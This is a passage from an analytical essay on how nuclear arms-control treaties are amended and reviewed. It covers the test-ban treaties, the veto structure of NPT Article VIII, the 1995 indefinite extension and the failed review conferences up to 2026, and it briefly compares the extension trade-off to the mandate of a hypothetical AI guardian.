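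The campaigners used the time to form a caucus of the states that had asked for the conference, according to Schrag's *The Year of Skirmishes*. These states also looked for something to bargain with. Schrag writes that at the NPT's review conference in the late summer of 1990, they introduced a resolution tying a complete test ban to a substantial extension of the NPT, which was due to be decided in 1995. The nuclear powers wanted the extension but had no veto over it.

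The conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, as the Gulf War began. Stevens, Scott and Chernos (1991), in *Newsworthy*, put attendance at 95 parties; Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Annual Report 1991* (1991) gives 100. The six lead states had proposed the amendment, drafted by the network, that would have extended the ban to all nuclear testing. Mexico also suggested a system of sanctions for violators. The conference's president, the Indonesian foreign minister Ali Alatas, said that governments should stop hiding behind arguments that had long since failed.

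The United States and Britain repeated that they opposed a complete ban for the time being. Theirs were two of the three votes the amendment could not pass without, so the conference closed without agreement on it. On the last full day of work, the six sponsors and Nigeria, the Philippines and Tanzania submitted a draft decision, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A minister told the House of Lords that the majority had adopted a text acknowledging the complexity of the subject and asking Alatas to consult governments with a view to resuming "at an appropriate time" (Hansard, 1991).

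Britain voted against even that. It explained in Hansard's *Partial test ban treaty* that the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, was a better forum. Stevens and colleagues reported that the United States refused to attend or pay for any further session.

In December 1991 the UN General Assembly voted on the matter, with 110 states in favour, the United States and Britain against, and 35 abstaining (UN General Assembly, *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1991). The Soviet Union, the third veto holder, voted in favour.

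The result supports Andersen's 1955 argument against a conference to review the UN Charter, which was that calling a meeting does not change the great powers' interests. The test-ban conference did make two governments defend their position in public for two weeks. It may have added to the pressure on them, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the end of the Cold War.

### A new treaty with a harder rule

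A complete ban became negotiable when American policy changed. Congress imposed a moratorium on testing in 1992, and in 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, the forum Britain had preferred, began to negotiate a new treaty. The Conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the finished text in August 1996. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3.

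The new treaty has still not entered into force. Its Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, those that took part in the 1996 Geneva talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing for good while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. The list addressed that concern, but it also gave each of the 44 states a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

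By 2012, 36 of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force had done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, which raised the number of missing ratifications to nine.

Even if the three Original Parties had approved the 1991 amendment and sent it home for ratification later in the decade, the US Senate might have blocked it. Britain ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1998 and Russia in 2000, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The same vote on the amendment would have left the United States as the only Original Party holding out. Under Article II of the 1963 treaty, however, a later Senate could have completed the ban by approving the amendment,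 which would then have bound every party to that treaty, as long as a majority had ratified. Under Article XIV of the CTBT, an American ratification today would still leave eight other states to persuade.

Governments have meanwhile mostly behaved as if the complete ban existed. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and a declaration published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, notes that the countries concerned then pledged not to test again. The declaration asks all states to keep up a moratorium until the treaty takes effect. Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test. This large change in state behaviour happened without an amendment or a treaty in force, and it rests on promises that each government can drop when it likes. *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (Hanson, 2026) lists renewed threats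 to resume testing among the strains on the nuclear order.

### Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, clause by clause

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All the others promise never to acquire such a device and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

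The first paragraph of Article VIII repeats Article II of the test-ban treaty almost word for word. The second, which Shaker quotes in full, is much more demanding. With the 191 parties that Hanson counts, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Any party may propose an amendment. It sends the text to the depositary governments, again the United States, Britain and Russia, and they circulate it to all parties.
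2. If one third of the parties ask (64 states), the depositaries must convene a conference.
3. A majority of all the parties (96 states), and not only of those voting, must approve the amendment.
4. This majority must include every nuclear-weapon state that is a party. It must also include every other party that was a member of the IAEA's Board of Governors on the date when the depositaries circulated the amendment.
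5. Ratification needs a majority of the same make-up: 96 states, with all the nuclear-weapon states and all those Board members among them.
6. The amendment then enters into force only for the states that have ratified it. Any other party can join later by ratifying.

The Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, has 35 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states. Some of the members change every year. In 2024–25, India and Pakistan were the only members outside the NPT, so the other 33 could each have vetoed an amendment circulated that year. Besides the five nuclear-weapon states, these included Germany and Japan, which have long experience of nuclear industry, as well as Burkina Faso, Luxembourg and Paraguay.

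The Board members with a veto over an amendment are those serving on the date it is circulated. A state that leaves the Board later keeps its veto for as long as the amendment is pending, and a state that joins later does not gain one. In theory, a sponsor could wait for a friendlier Board before submitting a text. The number of vetoes could also grow without any change to the NPT if the IAEA enlarged its Board. IAEA members adopted an amendment to do this in 1999, but *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports that it had still not entered into force after twenty-six years.

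### Why the drafters made it so hard

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT as co-chairs of the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The first American draft, of August 1965, had no amendment clause. The Soviet draft the following month copied the test-ban treaty's procedure but extended the veto to all parties that possessed nuclear weapons. The draft that the two governments presented jointly on 24 August 1967 added the second group of veto holders, the Board members.

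The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, explains that the co-chairs wanted a difficult procedure because they regarded the rules on amendment and review as essential to the treaty's strength. Non-nuclear governments saw amendments and review conferences as ways to put pressure on the nuclear powers and even to end the discrimination between the two classes of party. Moscow feared this, and when the co-chairs discussed review conferences in December 1966, the Soviet negotiators proposed wording meant to keep the conferences from weakening the treaty's basic obligations.

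Shaker found that the drafters gave no reason for the Board members' veto, either in Geneva or in the General Assembly, and that no other government asked for one. He infers that the veto reflected the IAEA's central role in carrying out the treaty, and that states on the Board when an amendment was proposed would be well placed to judge it. This is plausible, but it only supports consulting those states, not giving them a veto. Some governments may have cared more that the rule gave non-nuclear states their only vetoes in the treaty.

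On 19 October 1967, Romania proposed the rule that an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Under the joint draft of 1967, an amendment would have bound every party once it entered into force. A non-nuclear state without a seat on the Board had no veto, so a majority could have imposed new duties on it. Romania objected that states could not accept such risks in a treaty that touched their most important interests. Other members of the committee supported the proposal, and the co-chairs adopted it in their draft of January 1968.

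Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, was the only member of the committee to speak for the earlier version. Its delegate found it hard to imagine a treaty whose obligations differed between states. He also thought the "double veto", by nuclear-weapon states and by Board members, already guaranteed that only widely acceptable amendments would pass. Other governments disliked the double veto. Argentina called the conditions too rigid for a field that was changing so fast. Dahomey, now Benin, accepted that the nuclear powers should have a veto in a test-ban or disarmament treaty, which mainly restricts them, but not in a treaty that mainly restricts everybody else.

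Shaker reasonably concludes that the drafters should have picked one protection or the other. If an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, most of the usual reasons for a veto no longer apply, because a state that dislikes the change can stay out. If 33 states can each block an amendment, any that passes will be acceptable to so many states that binding the rest does less harm. Together, the two rules make an amendment very unlikely to pass but still allow one that does to split the treaty. An amendment with the minimum of 96 ratifications would leave 95 states under the old text.

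There is still a case for having both a veto and a right to stay out, because a state can suffer from a change it has not accepted. If its neighbours amended the treaty to relax their own duties, it would face a greater threat even though its own obligations had not changed. A right to stay out would not protect it from this. A veto would, but a state has one only if it is a nuclear power or happened to be on the Board at the right time.

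### The arithmetic of many vetoes

A simple model shows how much the number of veto holders matters. If k states hold a veto and each independently ratifies a given amendment with probability p, the probability that all of them ratify is p^k.

| Veto holders (k) | Rule | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 5 | UN Charter | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
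| 33 | NPT, with the Board of 2024–25 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 35 | NPT, if all Board members were parties | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 44 | Entry into force of the 1996 test-ban treaty | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

If each government has a 95% chance of ratifying (p = 0.95), an amendment has more than a 75% chance of passing with five veto holders, but less than a 20% chance with 33. With 33, each state would need to be about 98% likely to ratify for the amendment to have a 50% chance, and about 99.7% likely for it to have a 90% chance. Few governments are that reliable about anything that has to go through a parliament. Even if no government dislikes the amendment, elections, crowded legislative calendars and neglect are enough to bring p below 0.98.

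But the states' decisions are not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated chance of success too low or too high. States often decide together, because allies follow a leading power and negotiators assemble package deals that give each government something it wants if all of them ratify. If the 33 decisions were perfectly linked, so that either all the states ratified or none did, the chance of success at p = 0.95 would be 0.95, however many states held a veto.

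If each of k states ratifies with probability p, the chance that all of them ratify is lowest when their refusals overlap as little as possible. That minimum is 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that number is negative. For five states at p = 0.95 it is 0.75, slightly below the 0.77 that independence gives. For 33 states it is zero, because if each state refuses one amendment in twenty, twenty states refusing different amendments are enough to block all of them. A small group of veto holders is therefore fairly likely to agree however their decisions are related, provided each member is likely to ratify. In a large group, the chance of agreement depends almost entirely on how the members' decisions are related.

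States can also gain by holding out. When 32 of 33 states have ratified, the last can demand large concessions, and each of the others can foresee this and prefer to go last. The Soviet Union did something similar over the enlargement of the Security Council. Several of the states that have yet to ratify the 1996 test-ban treaty seem to be waiting for a rival to do so: China for the United States, Pakistan for India, and Egypt for Israel. Each refusal now helps to justify others, but a deal that persuaded one state to ratify might lead another to follow.

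The model captures little about real opposition. The test-ban treaty has the easiest rule in the table, with only three vetoes, but its one attempted amendment failed because two of the three governments holding vetoes opposed it. For them p was close to zero, so the number of other veto holders made no difference.

### What the clause has frozen

No party has ever brought an NPT amendment to a vote, and there appears to be no record of a formal proposal under Article VIII. Defence Journal's *Dichotomous Nuclear Division An Exegesis* (2018), an essay in a Pakistani military magazine, argues that no article had changed in fifty years because of the nuclear-weapon states' veto. If so, the veto has worked by deterring proposals, since no nuclear-weapon state has had an amendment to refuse. The 28 or so other vetoes would also discourage a sponsor, even if all five nuclear powers supported it.

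It is more surprising that no state has proposed an amendment to the NPT than that none has been adopted. Sixty-four states, a third of the parties, could force an amendment conference, and the states that campaigned for the test-ban conference showed how to do it. Shaker thought such a conference would be particularly useful under the NPT because a third of the parties can call one, whereas review conferences after the first require a majority. In practice, the review conferences have met every five years, so dissatisfied governments have had a regular place to complain without proposing an amendment.

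Some parts of the NPT are outdated. Article V promises non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for large excavations. According to Timerbaev, no country ever officially asked for this service, because of the contamination risk and the lack of a convincing need. The article remains in the treaty but does little harm, since no country wants the service.

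The definition of a nuclear-weapon state has had larger effects. India, Pakistan and Israel do not meet it, because none of them had exploded a nuclear device by the end of 1966, so they could join only by giving up their weapons. The drafters intended this, since a flexible definition would have rewarded any state that built a bomb by giving it a better legal status. But these three nuclear-armed states have stayed outside the treaty as a result, and admitting them on other terms would need the consent of every veto holder.

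As with the test ban, governments that wanted stronger rules on disarmament wrote a separate treaty. Hanson traces the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to non-nuclear states' frustration with the NPT, especially after its 2015 review conference failed. These states regarded the new treaty as an addition to the NPT and stayed in both. No nuclear-armed state has joined the new treaty, so it does not bind the governments whose weapons it was meant to prohibit.

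### Whether the bargain could survive an amendment

Defenders of Article VIII make a serious argument that the NPT is a trade whose parts depend on one another. One of the principles the General Assembly set out for the treaty in 1965 was an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states (Herrera and Credi 2025, *Nuclear Weapons 2*). In the resulting bargain, non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for a right to peaceful nuclear energy and, in Article VI, the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

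The negotiators could not have made that promise much stronger. Romania wanted concrete disarmament measures within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this in March 1968 because it thought the demand would wreck cooperation on the treaty. In May, Soviet diplomats asked the United States about adding the elimination of nuclear stockpiles to the text. The United States objected, and the Soviet Union dropped the idea to avoid delay.

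If a conference reopened the treaty, non-nuclear states would probably start with Article VI. The nuclear powers might respond by demanding stricter inspections or a narrower right to withdraw, and countries with nuclear industries would then want something in exchange. A government that disliked the direction of the talks could decide that the treaty it had signed no longer existed, and leave. This could happen even if no amendment passed, because the negotiation alone could show that the parties no longer agree on the bargain. The risk looks greater than usual now. Hanson describes expanding arsenals, a widespread belief among non-nuclear states that the nuclear powers have abandoned their side of the bargain, and the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which is a party to the treaty.

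This is a good reason to protect Articles I to VI, but a weaker one to protect everything else equally, including a defunct provision on peaceful explosions. It hardly explains why the protection should depend on who sits on the IAEA's Board in a particular year. The argument also holds only if leaving the text alone keeps the bargain stable. In 1968 non-nuclear states gave up something definite and received a promise without a deadline. If the nuclear powers do not honour that promise, the other parties cannot use Article VIII to make it more precise without the consent of every state that made it. Hanson thinks the nuclear-weapon states mainly want to preserve the existing order, and the amendment clause suits that aim very well.

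## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences and the 1995 extension

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have never amended it, but they have met eleven times to review how it is working. At the 1995 meeting they also had to decide how long the treaty would last. A simple majority could decide this without any ratifications, and the decision bound every party. The parties conduct the reviews by consensus, and the last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without agreement on substance.

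### What a review conference can do

Article VIII(3) of the NPT called for a conference five years after the treaty entered into force, to check whether the parties were carrying out its provisions and serving the purposes in its preamble. A majority of the parties could ask for another every five years after that. A review conference cannot penalise a state that breaks the rules. It also cannot change the text, because that requires the amendment procedure, in which about thirty states hold a veto.

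The treaty does not require these conferences to work by consensus. Under the conferences' own rules of procedure, delegates should make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority vote after a 48-hour delay, but no conference has ever voted on a final document. A vote would probably achieve little, because the conference cannot make a nuclear-weapon state disarm or a non-nuclear state accept more inspections. A text adopted over such a state's objection would mainly record the objection.

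Consensus also gives a final document whatever legal weight it has, because consensus can show that the parties agree on how to interpret the treaty. The International Law Commission's *Text of the draft conclusions with commentaries thereto* (2014) requires the parties to be aware of such an agreement and accept it, but the agreement need not be legally binding. Arms Control Law's *My 2011 Book Favorably Cited by International Law Commission Report* (2014), a blog post by an NPT scholar, argues that review conferences' consensus documents contain such agreements, but acknowledges that this is controversial.

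The legal effect of a review conference's final document probably differs from sentence to sentence. A sentence saying that states can join the NPT only as non-nuclear-weapon states interprets the treaty, while one saying that the nuclear-weapon states will ratify the test-ban treaty records a political commitment. A government that breaks such a commitment can expect criticism but has not broken the NPT.

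Diplomats draft with this difference in mind. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) shows that the 2010 conference adopted only its conclusions and recommendations. It "took note" of the much longer review of the treaty's operation, which a footnote describes as the president's responsibility. Many of the review's paragraphs report only that "numerous" or "many" states held a view, which is little evidence of a common understanding.

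Governments treat the agreed documents as having lasting relevance. Under the 2026 agenda, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), delegates were to review the treaty taking into account what the 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences had adopted.

### The record since 1975

Diplomats count a review conference as a success if it adopts a substantive text, meaning one that assesses how the parties have carried out the treaty or sets out what they should do next. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed by this standard, but both approved a procedural report on their organisation and work. The 2022 conference also fixed the dates of the next review cycle and set up a working group.

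| Conference | Substantive outcome | What blocked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration | |
| 1980 | None | Nuclear disarmament, above all a complete test ban |
| 1985 | Final declaration, which recorded a disagreement about the test ban | |
| 1990 | None | The test ban |
| 1995 | Three decisions and a resolution, but no agreed review | Whether the nuclear powers had honoured Article VI, on disarmament |
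| 2000 | Final document with 13 disarmament steps | |
| 2005 | None | The standing of the commitments made in 2000, the Middle East and Iran |
| 2010 | Action plan of 64 points | |
| 2015 | None | A proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | None | References to Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | None | A paragraph on Iran |

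Four of the eleven conferences agreed on a substantive final document, six did not, and 1995 was a mixed case. Two of the four successes depended on delegates not having to agree on everything in the document. In 1985 the parties wrote both positions on the test ban into the declaration, and in 2010 they left the contested review to the conference president.

### The decision of 1995

The early American and Soviet drafts of the NPT gave it unlimited duration. Italy and other non-nuclear governments did not want to bind themselves permanently to an unequal treaty whose effects they could not foresee, so the co-chairs changed the draft in January 1968. Article X(2) of the final text gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. A conference would then decide, by a majority of all the parties, between three options:

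1. The treaty could continue indefinitely, with no further decision on its duration.
2. It could continue for one fixed period and then expire.
3. It could continue for a series of fixed periods.

Hanson lists termination as another option the parties had in 1995. Article X(2) does not mention termination, though a single short extension would have ended the treaty a few years later.

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. The parties had decided to hold the treaty's fifth review at the same time, according to the Acronym Institute, so delegates assessed the nuclear powers' conduct while deciding whether to make the treaty permanent.

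In early May, Canada submitted a proposal for indefinite extension with more than a hundred co-sponsors. The treaty had fewer than 180 parties, so the proposal already had a majority. Indonesia and ten other states proposed successive 25-year periods, each starting automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. The conference's president, Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid a vote that would leave a large minority on record against the treaty's future. Drawing on South African proposals, he put together a package that the conference could adopt without a vote.

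The package contained three decisions:

- Decision 1 strengthened the review process. Conferences would continue every five years, with a preparatory meeting of ten working days in each of the three years before. They would look forward as well as back, and identify where the parties should make further progress.
- Decision 2 set out twenty principles and objectives. It called for a complete test-ban treaty no later than 1996, an early end to negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
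- Decision 3 stated that a majority existed for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely.

Arab governments objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel stayed outside it. The conference therefore also adopted a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that called on every state in the Middle East to join the NPT and put its nuclear facilities under international inspection. The resolution supported creating a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the region.

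Decision 3 refers to the other two decisions but does not make the extension depend on them, and it does not mention the Middle East resolution. At the 2000 and 2010 conferences, the parties nevertheless called that resolution an essential part of the basis on which they had extended the treaty without a vote. The extension was legally unconditional, but many governments that accepted it regarded it as one side of a deal.

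The majority rule made the deal possible. Opponents of indefinite extension knew they would lose a vote, so they had reason to settle for concessions, which supporters made because they wanted broad acceptance. If Article X(2) had given vetoes to as many states as the amendment clause does, any one of those states could have held out for the length of extension it preferred.

### Whether non-nuclear states gave up their leverage

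Critics of the 1995 decision argue that non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure. The nuclear powers had needed these states' votes to keep the treaty from expiring, and indefinite extension ended that need. Hanson writes that non-nuclear governments accepted the extension under pressure, that some now regret it, and that the treaty left them no way to make the nuclear powers keep their side of the bargain. Dhanapala himself warned at the time that a permanent treaty should not mean permanent "nuclear apartheid".

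Later events give the critics some support. Decision 2 asked the nuclear powers to show the utmost restraint over testing until the test ban took effect. China tested three days after the conference closed, and a month later France announced a new series of tests. But negotiators did meet the one objective with a deadline, which was to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996. Talks were already under way, so it is hard to know how much the extension contributed.

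Supporters of indefinite extension replied that a treaty that could expire would have left everyone less secure. The NPT protects a non-nuclear state mainly through its neighbours' promises not to build a bomb. If those promises might lapse in 2020, a cautious government would start preparing some years earlier, perhaps by building an enrichment plant it did not otherwise need, and its neighbours would notice. Expiry would also have hurt non-nuclear states more than the nuclear powers, so the threat to let the treaty lapse was not very credible.

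Each additional renewal also adds a risk that the treaty will lapse. Suppose that each renewal has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others. Over a century, a treaty renewed every 25 years would have about an 81% chance of surviving its four renewals (0.95⁴), while one renewed every five years would have about a 36% chance of surviving its twenty (0.95²⁰).

Indonesia's proposal would have avoided much of this risk, because the treaty would have continued unless a majority acted to end it. But a majority would very rarely have wanted to end it, so the nuclear powers would have had little to fear from the option. The leverage that non-nuclear states lost in 1995 was only as strong as the danger to the treaty. The founders of an AI guardian would face the same trade-off between leverage and risk if they gave its mandate an expiry date.

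### Interpretation: peaceful explosions, new nuclear states and exports

The clearest case of a review conference updating the NPT concerns Article V, the promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The 1996 test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, unless its parties later agree by consensus to allow peaceful ones and amend the treaty. In 2000 the NPT's review conference affirmed that Article V should be interpreted in light of the test-ban treaty. All the parties at the conference thus agreed, without any ratifications, to read Article V as having almost no remaining effect.

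It was an easy case, because no country wanted the service and nobody stood to lose anything. The parties could even rely on a treaty that was not in force.

The 2000 conference also had to respond to India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. The United Nations' *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000) declares that the tests gave neither country the status of a nuclear-weapon state, or any special status. The parties thus agreed to keep the treaty's existing definition of a nuclear-weapon state rather than update it.

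A third example concerns nuclear exports. Article III of the NPT requires inspections of the nuclear material and equipment that a party supplies to a non-nuclear state. Under Decision 2 of 1995, new supply contracts should also require the buyer to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. The main exporting countries had already adopted this condition in 1992, and the conference extended it to all the treaty's members. In 2008 the same exporters exempted India, which has facilities that are not open to inspection. The 2010 conference repeated the condition but did not reverse the exemption.

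Article VI, the promise to negotiate on disarmament, is the most important and most disputed case. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the final document linked this to Article VI. On a generous reading, the parties agreed that Article VI requires elimination, not only negotiation. But the undertaking had no deadline, and it was one of a list of practical steps that the nuclear-weapon states mostly did not carry out.

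### What became of the 13 steps and the 64 actions

The final document of 2000 listed 13 steps towards disarmament. The plan adopted in 2010 had 22 actions on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Many of these 64 actions only encourage states to do something, and nobody could say for certain whether the states have done it. The following commitments were specific enough to check.

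| Commitment | Where the parties made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the 1996 test-ban treaty into force | 2000 and 2010 | Not in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Observe a moratorium on tests until then | 2000 and 2010 | Only North Korea has announced tests since; the United States accuses China of one in 2020 |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 2000, with a target of five years; 2010, to begin immediately | No treaty |
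| Bring the START II arms-reduction treaty into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | START II never took effect; the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
| Bring New START, the next US–Russian arms treaty, into force | 2010 | In force from 2011; expired in February 2026 without a successor |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 2010 | Not held |
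| Respect the ban on armed attacks on nuclear installations | 2010 | Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant; the United States and Israel attacked Iranian facilities under international inspection |

The review conference contributed little to the one clear success, New START, which the American and Russian presidents had signed seven weeks before the parties adopted the action plan. The moratorium on testing also began before 2000, though reaffirming it at each conference may have made it harder to break.

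A resolution text reproduced by the Disarmament and Security Centre, a New Zealand peace organisation, expresses "deep concern at the limited progress" on the 13 steps. Hanson concludes that the disarmament promises of both conferences achieved very little. Governments could also disown these promises. By 2005 the United States no longer accepted all the steps it had agreed to five years earlier, and the dispute over their status helped cause that year's conference to fail.

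A broken promise could also damage later reviews. Arab states supported the 2010 document in exchange for a plan to hold a Middle East conference in 2012, which grew out of the 1995 resolution. When that conference did not take place, they asked the 2015 review conference to call a new one on stricter terms. The United States refused, with British and Canadian support, and the review conference ended without a final document.

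### May 2026

The eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran in less than a year. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States spent part of the first day objecting to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

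To leave time for bargaining, the president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, released a first draft on 6 May, midway through the second week (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). In 2022, delegates had not seen a first draft until the final week. Viet cut the text from thirteen pages to eight in the sixteen days after he released it.

The United States wanted the document to fault Iran for breaching its inspection agreement. Iran rejected this and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The first draft dealt with both subjects at length. A later version supported a diplomatic solution, but Elbahtimy notes in *One Day To Go* that the third revision dropped that support and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The last draft kept those words in a paragraph that expressed concern about breaches of inspection agreements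 in general. The draft no longer mentioned the attacks on Iran, and the paragraph was in brackets because delegations had not agreed to it.

Viet removed a good deal else in search of consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last. Among the passages that had disappeared or become weaker were:

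- the urgency of nuclear disarmament;
- criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals;
- no first use of nuclear weapons, and a successor to New START;
- a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons;
- human control over nuclear weapons;
- North Korea's nuclear programme;
- the safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant;
- the stationing of nuclear weapons on allies' territory.

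The first draft also repeated that the indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear states had accepted the 1995 decision on that understanding, but the last draft left the statement out.

Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Russia apparently got the passages on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia removed. The United States tried to delete support for the test-ban treaty, but a large majority of the parties kept it in.

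The president, Viet, circulated the last draft at midnight, as the final day began. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) says he could then either put the text to the conference, which would force Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to object in public, or announce that there was no agreement. At about 5 p.m. on 22 May, he told delegates that he would not put the document forward. He said afterwards that "no one blocked consensus" and that he had wanted to stay neutral.

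His decision spared any objector the public blame for the conference's failure, which is the only penalty for blocking agreement under the consensus rule. Russia took that blame alone in 2022. Because no government had to object formally in 2026, nobody can be sure which ones would have.

The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the last draft and accused Iran of holding the treaty's members hostage. Iran's delegate accused two nuclear-armed states of attacking his country and using the conference to distort the facts. This was the third review conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before. The treaty and its obligations nevertheless remain in force.

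### One dispute or many

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each broke down over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Some evidence supports his account of 2026. The United States said it would have joined a consensus on the last draft, and Russia regretted that the conference president had not put it forward. Without the paragraph on Iran, the conference might have adopted a document.

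Others see the regional disputes as symptoms. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Kingston Reif calls the dispute over Iran the proximate cause of the conference's failure, while Ankit Panda sees a longer fragmentation, driven mainly by discord between Russia, the United States and China. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also identifies Iran as the primary cause but suggests that something else might have broken the conference if Iran had not. It notes that only Russia blocked agreement in 2022, while several countries were prepared to do so in 2026.

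The wider explanation is more convincing, partly because Viet had already deleted most of the other bracketed issues, which left Iran as the only one in the last draft. Elbahtimy adds that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the weakened text passed.

The last session also fits the wider explanation. The United States, with Japan's support, proposed that the conference adopt seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. The paragraphs had nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme, but Russia and China opposed the proposal, and Chatham House reports that Iran did too. Removing the Iran paragraph would therefore not have settled everything. Their opposition does not prove that these governments opposed the reforms themselves, since China objected to picking out one part of a package, which is a normal negotiating position.

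### Attempts to repair the review process

The parties have been trying to improve the reviews since 1995. The annual preparatory meetings created that year were supposed to send recommendations to each conference, but the Acronym Institute records that the first three produced none. The 2010 conference recommended that the UN Secretariat employ one official to support the process, funded by voluntary contributions. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on reform. It operated under the same rules as the conference that created it and could not agree on recommendations either.

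The most substantial proposal in 2026 was to question the nuclear-weapon states about how they were carrying out the treaty. They would present national reports and discuss them with the other parties. Earlier drafts required this in every five-year cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the final draft limited it to the next cycle, dropped the requirement for interactive discussion, and moved the presentations to a "private plenary", which probably excluded civil society and international organisations. Even this version was lost when the conference rejected the separate decision.

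The Netherlands and other states proposed a shorter cycle, with two preparatory meetings instead of three and the next conference in 2030. The proposal did not attract enough support, and the parties kept to 2031. Meeting a year earlier would have done little about the disagreements that ended the last three conferences.

Goodman's advice to focus less on regional disputes has a better chance of producing a final document, but it would be hard to follow. The Middle East resolution was part of the deal that made the treaty permanent, and Arab governments would have good reason to complain if later conferences treated it as a distraction. A conference that said little about Iran, North Korea or Ukraine would also avoid the cases where states most need to know what the treaty requires.

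Before the 2026 conference, some diplomats and analysts argued that the reviews do not need an agreed document, because inspections and the treaty's other daily work continue without one. Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing", since a treaty's authority depends on its members' continued acceptance and the NPT's members can no longer agree on its main problems. Without a consensus document, the parties also lose their main way of recording a shared legal interpretation of the treaty, and the NPT has no working amendment procedure to use instead.

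The rules already allow a conference to override a lone objector by a two-thirds vote, though no conference has used this procedure. In 2026 a vote might have produced a strong text on disarmament, but the nuclear-weapon states would probably have voted against it and denied that it reflected any agreement on the treaty's meaning. A majority could vote to state its view of Article VI, but it could not make that view the parties' common interpretation.

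## Nuclear safeguards and security: ratified amendments, board decisions and voluntary protocols

The UN Charter and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) both give certain states a veto over amendments. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many of the same governments negotiated in 1956, gives no state a veto, and its members have amended it three times. But a 1999 amendment to enlarge the Agency's Board of Governors is still 50 ratifications short of taking effect. In the same years, largely the same states tightened the rules on nuclear inspections and on guarding nuclear material, partly by amending another treaty and partly through decisions and voluntary agreements that left the treaties unchanged.

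### Article XVIII of the Statute

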